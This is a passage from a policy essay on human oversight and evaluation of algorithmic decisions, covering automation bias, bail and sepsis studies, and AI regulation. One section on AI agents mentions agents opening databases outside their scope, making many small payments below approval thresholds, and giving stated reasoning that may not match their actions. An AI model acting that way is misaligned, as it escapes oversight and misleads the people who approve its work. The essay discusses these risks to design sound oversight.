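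Warnings and training help less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and involved no real patients, but its results pose a problem for Article 14, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

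The studies Green reviewed found that explaining a machine's reasoning did not help people make better use of its predictions. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, perhaps because an explanation can make an answer look more carefully reasoned than it is.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Green drew on research published up to 2021 and did not combine the results statistically. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

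Combining people with AI tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73 per cent right and people 55 per cent. Together they got 69 per cent, because people too often overruled the AI when it was right. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

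The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to performance losses on average when the task was to make a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed a gain, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the measured effects came from such tasks.

Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by a wide margin, so an office that adds a good model to its existing staff may well improve. That supports giving caseworkers the model, but oversight is supposed to improve on what the model does by itself. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much better at many tasks since. If the pattern still holds, these advances make oversight harder, because people will less often be better than the system they are checking.

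In real decisions, many judges have the opposite problem to automation bias. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether judges' overrides improved on the algorithm's recommendations. Like the New York bail study, theirs relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and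 fairness. They seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) reported a different result from another court. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessments did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions worse. The two studies differ too much in their algorithms, courts and methods for either to refute the other, so a city that wants to know whether its caseworkers' overrides help will have to measure their effect.

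Discrimination is perhaps the problem people most want overseers to catch. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), participants made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both. The fair system led to less gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

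This weakens the case for oversight as a protection against discrimination. As with the city's fraud scores, the bias shows up only when someone compares results for whole groups, so the participants could miss it without being unusually careless.

### Who takes the blame

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight can do more harm than none, because it makes bad systems look safe. His clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but thought judges' discretion would deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does,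 the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

Oversight can also shift blame for a failure onto a human operator who had little real control, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

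Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief complained of "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully. But the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool, and a rule that an officer must check each match made that choice easier to defend.

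Blame can also make automation bias worse. Suppose a caseworker approves a claim that the system flagged as high risk, and it turns out to be fraudulent. Her manager will want to know why she ignored the warning. If she refuses an honest claim with the same flag, she can say that she followed the system, and the claimant may never appeal. A caseworker who wants to avoid trouble will follow the system. If people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can understand and change, managers have a reason to remove this incentive.

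### Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Given these problems, Green wants governments to stop treating a human reviewer as a licence to use an algorithm. An agency should first have to show that using it is a good idea. His procedure for high-stakes decisions has roughly five steps:

1. The agency checks whether the use crosses a "red line" and should be banned however accurate the algorithm is. Green puts police facial recognition in this category.
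2. It assesses how much individual judgement the decision needs, and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.
3. If people will work with the algorithm, it tests them doing so, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would use it.
4. It plans how to monitor them after launch, for example by recording overrides and checking whether they differ by race.
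5. It publishes its case, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the proposal before anyone uses the algorithm.

The second step allows a range of answers. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion by itself. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should remain mainly in charge and use the algorithm only as far as experiments show that it improves their decisions.

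For the city, the procedure would probably separate two questions that its current system treats as one. Predicting which claims are fraudulent mostly requires finding patterns in data, while deciding whether to withhold someone's rent money during an investigation requires judgement about hardship. The council might therefore use the score to select files for checking but not to stop payments. Before using the score even for that, it would want evidence that caseworkers make better decisions with it than without it.

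A 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a working model for the last step. It requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. The department submits a public report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes.

A small city can't easily run the two rounds of experiments the proposal requires before it buys software. Cities could share results, but Green himself cites evidence that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details, which limits how far results from one office apply to another. Councillors may also lack the expertise to challenge a confident report from a vendor.

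A deeper objection is that the procedure requires evidence for algorithms but not for the human decisions they would replace. If caseworkers are now refusing many honest claims, a year of laboratory tests leaves those claimants worse off. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways, but agencies often don't. It would be fairer to test both the old process and the new one and let the council compare the results.

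The procedure rightly makes the department head responsible for judging whether the model is suitable. If it performs badly, the council can ask her why she approved it, and she can't easily blame a caseworker for missing the errors.

### When checking individual cases works

Caseworkers are still useful under institutional oversight. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), one of the more encouraging studies Green cites, looked at Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. During a period when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow the faulty scores than the correct ones. They had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

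One way to improve the odds is to give overseers fewer cases. If the city's model flags 1,000 of its 20,000 monthly claims, spending half an hour on each flagged claim would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time caseworkers. Giving every claim ten minutes would take about 21. But the other 19,000 decisions would be automated. In Britain, the city would have to give those claimants information and a way to challenge the result. In the EU, it would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

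It also helps if people make up their own minds first. A caseworker could read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score. Green regards this approach as promising and cites experiments in which it improved how people used an algorithm's advice. Similarly, the EU rule on biometric matches requires two people to confirm a match separately. The caseworker may still abandon a correct decision once she sees the score, but there will be a record of how often she does.

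The office can use such records to find out whether overrides help. If half of all flagged claims are honest, then about half of the claims a caseworker cleared by tossing a coin would be honest. A caseworker's overrides are useful only if she does clearly better than that. The bail study suggests that caseworkers will differ widely in how well they override, and that the city might do best to let the good ones override freely and ask the others to consult a colleague.

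Identifying the good caseworkers takes a lot of data, however. The city establishes the truth for only 500 claims a month. If it picks them evenly from all claims, about 25 will be flagged, or about six for each of the four caseworkers. That is far too few to separate skill from luck within the first few months. The city would have to investigate many more flagged claims, including ones that caseworkers cleared. This would be worth paying for, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the caseworkers are improving the system or making it worse.

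### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are harder to oversee than systems whose recommendations a person checks one at a time. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email and payment services. It may take hundreds of actions while a caseworker reads one file.

Singapore published one of the first government frameworks for agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by its Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The framework is guidance for organisations and accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. The current version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends checkpoints where the agent must stop and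 wait for a person's approval.

Checkpoints are meant for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting records or making payments. Unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work, can also trigger a checkpoint. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the person who approves or rejects the request to justify the decision in writing.

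The framework gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use. CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs permission to edit them, and this permission expires at the end of the session. Permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of the same type looks suspicious. It also describes complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. This makes approval easier, but the user may be checking the description rather than the command. IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does.

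An agent has to wait at a checkpoint, so a person can stop a payment to the wrong landlord however fast the agent reached that step. The number of requests is a greater problem than the agent's speed. Suppose the city uses an agent to update claimants' records, and 4 per cent of its 5,000 daily actions need approval. At one minute each, the 200 requests take more than three hours to review. By the afternoon, the reviewer may be approving them without thinking.

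A checkpoint also misses harm that no single action reveals. If an agent mistakes weekly income for monthly income and changes 3,000 records accordingly, each edit may look reasonable. A reviewer who sees one edit at a time probably won't catch the mistake, though someone who reviewed the plan at the start might have. The same problem arises if an agent makes many small payments that each fall below the amount requiring approval.

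People who use agents regularly seem to move away from approving each step. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They may have learned to watch for trouble and step in, which could be a better use of attention than approving every step. But these are a company's figures about its own product, and they may not apply to work such as paying benefits, where a mistaken payment can't always be recovered, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code.

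IMDA suggests detecting careless approval by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them, but it may also mean that the agent rarely proposes bad actions. An organisation could distinguish the two by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer should reject, as airports do when they test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

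Some oversight is better left to fixed limits. IMDA recommends restricting which tools and data an agent can use, blocking an action by default if no reviewer is available, and sending alerts when something unusual happens. In a call for evidence opened in October, the ICO similarly expects an agent's autonomy to be a deliberate design choice, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). If the city's agent has no access to the payment system, it can't pay the wrong landlord, and the reviewer has one fewer type of request to approve.

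## What periodic evaluation has to measure, and when

A single case doesn't show how often a system is wrong, so somebody has to collect results from many cases and compare them with a standard, as a test before launch does once.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

Suppose the software company tests its fraud model on two years of past claims and finds that it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. The council approves the model on that basis. Drift can later make that figure wrong without anyone noticing, for example after the factory closure or the change to the claim form.

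The system's own decisions can also change the data. Investigators look for fraud where the scores are high, so that is where they find it. If the company retrains the model on the fraud they confirm, the next version will concentrate even more on the same kinds of claimant. Its results may seem to improve, because nobody is looking for the fraud it misses.

People also find new uses for a system. The city's housing department might notice the fraud scores in a shared database and use them to choose which tenants to inspect. The company never tested whether the scores predict anything about tenants.

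Some harm appears only after a pilot has ended. A claimant whom the city refuses in March may lose her flat in May and win her appeal in November, but a three-month pilot would record the refusal as correct.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) adds that a single assessment is not a sufficient safeguard, especially for newer tools, because some AI systems give variable outputs and their developers frequently update the underlying models. The first test is still worth doing because it can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, and it provides a baseline for later results.

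### The Epic sepsis model

One well-documented case is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a large supplier of health records software, released in 2018. The model scores patients' risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and alerts staff when the score is high. Patients are more likely to survive sepsis if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

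Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model produced alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

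Drift did not cause this gap. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model could therefore get credit for recognising patients whose doctors were already treating them. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a hospital buys such a model to learn about patients its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's figures did not measure how well the model identified them.

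*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, and that each hospital trains this version on its own patients using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site.

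The results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one hospital had to send alerts at a score of 14 and another group of hospitals at 37, so a threshold that works in one place could fail badly in another. The results also depended on the measure used. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers judged each visit as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged how well each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours. They also had to leave out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score for patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available.

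The feedback problem also affected this study. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, but an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. They could not count patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

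By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three after Epic released the replacement. Publishing a bad result was evidently not enough to end use of the old model.

### One evaluation cycle

An evaluation is more likely to change something if the organisation settles in advance what it will measure and what will happen next. For the city, one cycle could have six parts:

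1. **Purpose and baseline.** The council writes down what the model is for, which is to find fraud without delaying honest claims. It also records how the old process performed. If caseworkers used to hold up 6 per cent of honest claims, a model that flags 5 per cent is a small improvement. If they held up 2 per cent, it is a step backwards.
2. **Indicators.** The city measures the share of honest claims that the model flags, the share of fraud it misses, the length of delays and the number of successful appeals, for each group as well as overall. Claimants may know of harms that officials would not think to count, which is one reason to involve them in this choice.
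3. **A sample of outcomes.** Investigators establish the truth about a random selection of claims, whatever the model's score.
4. **Thresholds.** The council decides that a reliable finding of more than 7 per cent wrongful flags in any group is too many. It does so before it sees the results, because a department that has already spent the money can usually find a reason why 8 per cent is acceptable.
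5. **A named decision-maker.** One official receives the figures and has the authority to suspend the scoring.
6. **A consequence.** If the model crosses the threshold, scoring stops within a week unless the official publishes her reasons for continuing.

The last part requires an official to act to keep the system running. In most offices, a system keeps running until someone makes the case against it, and a busy official can put that off for months.

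The AAMC recommends a similar plan for AI tools in medical education. It advises institutions to define success before deployment, decide who will collect and review the data, and hold reviews monthly at first and then quarterly. It suggests lighter checks for less important tools.

The word "reliable" in the fourth part matters because small samples fluctuate. If the model wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims, 50 checked claims from the minority group will include two or three wrongful flags on average. Chance alone would produce four or more, a rate of at least 8 per cent, in about one month in four. A city that suspended its model every time this happened would soon stop taking the figures seriously.

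### Why checking only flagged claims hides errors

Investigating only the claims that the model flags, where most of the fraud should be, doesn't show how much fraud the model misses. Suppose the city does this for a month with 1,000 flagged claims and finds that 200 are fraudulent. It learns that four flags in five are wrong, but not how many of the 19,000 claims paid without investigation were fraudulent. The results from the flagged claims would be the same whether that number was 20, in which case the model catches nearly all fraud, or 800, in which case it catches a fifth.

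The city can check some groups at a higher rate than others, provided that each claim has a known chance of selection. It could check 250 of the 1,000 flagged claims, or one in four, and 250 of the other 19,000, or one in 76. If investigators find 50 fraudulent claims in the first sample, the city multiplies by four and estimates 200. If they find three in the second, it multiplies by 76 and estimates 228. The model would then be missing about half of all fraud. The second estimate is rough because it is based on only three cases, and the true figure for that group could easily be as low as 50 or as high as 650.

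Random checks also burden people whom nobody suspects. The city should therefore keep paying them during the check and ask for no more documents than it needs, so that checks meant to measure wrongful delays don't cause more of them.

### How many checks it takes to notice a change

Suppose the share of honest claims wrongly flagged rises from 5 to 8 per cent. With 20,000 claims a month, nearly all of them honest, that would mean about 600 more wrongful flags each month. The more claims the city checks, the sooner it can notice the increase.

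Statisticians usually plan for two kinds of error. A 5 per cent significance level means that if nothing has changed, the test will still report a change one time in 20. A power of 80 per cent means that if the rise is real, the test will detect it four times in five. For two periods with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of honest claims to check in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

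The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.08, n is about 1,060. The city checks 500 claims a month, 50 of them from the minority group. Treating all of these as honest, for simplicity, gives the following times:

| Rise in wrongful flags | Checks needed in each period | Time for all claimants | Time for the minority group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
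| 5% to 8% | 1,060 | 2 months | 21 months |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | under 1 month | 9 months |
| 5% to 15% | 140 | about 1 week | 3 months |

The city needs that many checks both before and after the change. For the minority group, that means 21 months to establish the old rate and another 21 to detect the new one. During the second period, the model would wrongly flag about 1,260 more of the group's claims than in the first.

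Quarterly reviews would therefore suit claimants as a whole but could badly mislead the council about the minority group. With 150 checks in each quarter, a comparison would miss a rise from 5 to 8 per cent about four times in five. A report of "no significant change" would be accurate but very weak evidence that the rate had not risen. The city would need to check more people from the group, since more frequent reviews would leave even fewer new cases for each one.

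If 250 of the 500 monthly checks went to the minority group, the city could detect the rise in that group in a little over four months, and equally fast in everyone else. It would then have to weight the results to get the right overall rate. The city could also save time by measuring the old rate before launch. If it knew that rate almost exactly, it would need only about 480 checks afterwards, which would take just under ten months at the original 50 a month.

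### Fixed intervals and event triggers

An organisation can evaluate a system on set dates or after set events, such as an update, a new claim form, a change in the law or a sudden rise in complaints. Evaluations on set dates catch slow drift because nobody has to notice a change first, and a department can't avoid them by deciding that an event was too minor to count. But a problem that starts the day after one evaluation can continue until the next.

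Event triggers are faster if there is something to measure straight away. When the company updates the model, the city can run the old and new versions on past claims whose outcomes it already knows. After a year of checks, the city has about 6,000 such claims, including 600 from the minority group. It can see which honest claimants only the new version would flag before the update affects anyone. This doesn't work for a new form or a factory closure, because the old claims no longer resemble the new ones.

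For those changes, the city can at least count flags. The count is available immediately, while investigators take weeks to establish whether a claim is honest. If the minority group makes 2,000 claims a month, the city could detect a rise in the share flagged from 5 to 8 per cent in about 16 days. Such a rise wouldn't show that the new flags are wrong, but it would be a good reason to start checking more of them, and that is much better than waiting 21 months. The city would need to record which claimants belong to the group, and some of them may reasonably dislike that.

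Neither method replaces the other, so a sensible schedule would include frequent counts of flags, a test before each update, a quarterly review for everyone, and enough extra checks to make the review meaningful for small groups.

### What current and coming laws require

The EU AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, with regular reviews and tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets beforehand. Under Article 72, the provider must also follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after launch. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to update the assessment when it goes out of date. For the invented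 city, these duties would start in December 2027 at the earliest.

None of the three articles sets a minimum frequency or a maximum error rate. This is understandable in a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control, but it leaves the provider to choose the standard for its own product. The provider also depends on the deployer for much of the evidence, such as which flagged claimants were honest. If the provider has reason to believe that the system does not comply with the law, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

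Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments. Daly's *Accountable Automated Decision-making* describes it as it stood in May 2023. A department answers 48 questions about a system's risks and 33 about how it will reduce them, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter rules on matters such as peer review, contingency plans and human decisions. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule and update the assessment when a system's function or scope changes.

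Daly criticised it for covering only new systems and having no sanctions. He also thought it could underestimate some harms, because the impact level depends partly on whether the effects are reversible. His example was Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare. It might not have counted as high-impact, since a government can cancel a debt. But cancelling the debt would not necessarily undo the harm to a claimant who had sold her car to pay it.

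The United States has a firmer rule for its federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that detecting benefit fraud is a high-impact use.

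Agencies have to test these systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Their impact assessments must include a schedule for reassessment, comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is closer to a complete evaluation cycle than the European and Canadian rules are, because it requires a specific person to accept the risk and sets a consequence for non-compliance. However, that consequence applies only when required procedures are missing. If an agency finds problems with a system's results, it must mitigate them, but the memorandum sets no error rate at which it has to stop using the system.

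There are exceptions for small, temporary pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The officer must review each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

Illinois SB 315 relies on annual audits. A fixed interval is easy to enforce, but for the reasons above, it doesn't guarantee that faults are found quickly or that an audit has enough data to find them.

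### When an update needs a fresh assessment

Companies would put off repairs if every change required a new approval, but if no change required one, a company could win approval for one model and supply another. Regulators have mostly responded by separating the changes a company planned and assessed in advance from those it did not.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which means a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies with the law, or any change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. Suppose the software company plans to retrain the fraud model every quarter on the same kinds of data, and includes this in the first assessment. Retraining within those limits does not require a new assessment. Adding the claimant's postcode as an input could require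 one, because the plan did not include it and it might lead to discrimination. M-25-21 also tells agencies to plan for reassessment after a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading, including a change in where or why they use the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea furthest. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results are good enough, and how the changes could affect patients. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This lets it repair a flawed model quickly, but the FDA has to trust it to run the tests honestly.

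Plans of this kind can miss a series of small changes. If each update raises the rate of wrongful flags by half a percentage point, six updates take it from 5 to 8 per cent. Detecting any one of these increases would take more than 31,000 checked claims in each period, or over five years of monthly checks. The city should therefore compare every new version with both the version it replaces and the one the council first approved.

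### What happened when the American deadline arrived

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with M-25-21 or stop using the systems in question. The Biden administration's memorandum had already set a similar deadline for December 2024, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies handled the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither published an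 update nor replied to the reporter.

Other agencies decided that some of their systems were not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a system for managing records. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But when the agency that wants to keep a system also decides whether the rules apply to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it reclassified the system to correct a mistake or to avoid the rules.

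Later agency policies could further weaken the high-impact category. In August, the government's personnel agency advised that AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Under the memorandum, pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision, so a tool's status depends heavily on how much weight recruiters give it in practice. In October, Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

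The duty to discontinue did have some effect. At least a few agencies paused or retired systems around the deadline, whereas many hospitals kept using Epic's first model despite the published evidence against it. The inventories don't show whether the systems the agencies dropped were the ones that worked worst, and agencies retire AI tools for many reasons. About 9 per cent of the roughly 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

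### New York's annual bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory annual audits. Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, according to the department's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

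The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids meaningless ratios based on a handful of people, but very small groups may go unchecked. The law does not require an employer to do anything about a bad ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

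Few audits were published. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find public results from only five companies two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. A firm that treats the score as one of several equal factors needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them and don't have to explain their answer, so outsiders can't tell an exempt firm from one that is ignoring the law.

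In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these have little effect if the department doesn't detect violations.

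### Cost, box-ticking and who pays the auditor

Good evaluation takes a lot of staff time. If establishing the truth about one claim takes three hours, 500 checks a month would occupy nine or ten full-time investigators, about three times the number needed to spend half an hour on each flagged claim. The problem is worse for smaller cities, which need just as many checks to detect a given change.

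Cities that use the same model could pool their results, and a provider is in a good position to organise this. But cities would still need some local results, because the Epic studies found that the same software performed very differently in different hospitals. A city could use the shared data to judge the model and a smaller local sample to check whether its own results differ. An occasional informal review may be enough for a tool that drafts routine letters. If a tool can stop rent money, the council should include the cost of checking when it decides whether the tool saves money, because any savings that disappear once checking is included depended on not knowing about the errors.

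New York's experience bears out the complaint that audits become a paper exercise. One remedy is to attach consequences to what an evaluation finds, as well as to whether it took place. But the more serious the consequences of a bad result, the more an organisation gains by arguing that the rules don't cover its system. Somebody other than the organisation using the system should therefore be able to review whether the rules apply, and organisations that claim an exemption should have to publish their reasons. Evaluators also need to know what to measure. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Congress's watchdog found that OMB's guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that handle sensitive information.

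The last problem is that the organisation under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for more work next year. Good evidence on this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

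The results may not carry over fully to AI audits, because discrimination in hiring is harder to measure twice than smoke from a chimney. But a regulator could still make each of the changes by collecting a fee from every provider, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of their work. The Comptroller's staff did something like this rechecking when they reread the 32 audits, which is the only reason anyone learned how much the first review had missed.

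## Who should take part in evaluation, and with what power

An independent auditor can still measure the wrong thing. For example, an audit of the invented city's fraud scores would overlook evictions if nobody had asked about them. One remedy is inclusive evaluation, in which the people affected by a system help choose the criteria, supply evidence and judge the result.

### Two reasons to include the people affected

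One reason to include claimants is that they know things the officials don't. The invented city counts wrongful flags and the length of delays, but not the claimant who borrows from a loan shark while the office holds her payment, or the one who drops an honest claim because a letter about extra documents frightened him. Officials might even see his withdrawal as a success, because a claim they doubted is gone.

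The other reason is that people have a claim to judge what others do to them. They would have this claim even if officials already knew about every harm. Someone still has to decide how many wrongful delays are acceptable for each fraud caught, and claimants can reasonably object if everyone who decides has a salary and will never have to wait for a benefit payment. Leo XIV's call for participation and recourse rests partly on this idea. Electing the city council gives claimants some say, but they are usually a small minority of voters.

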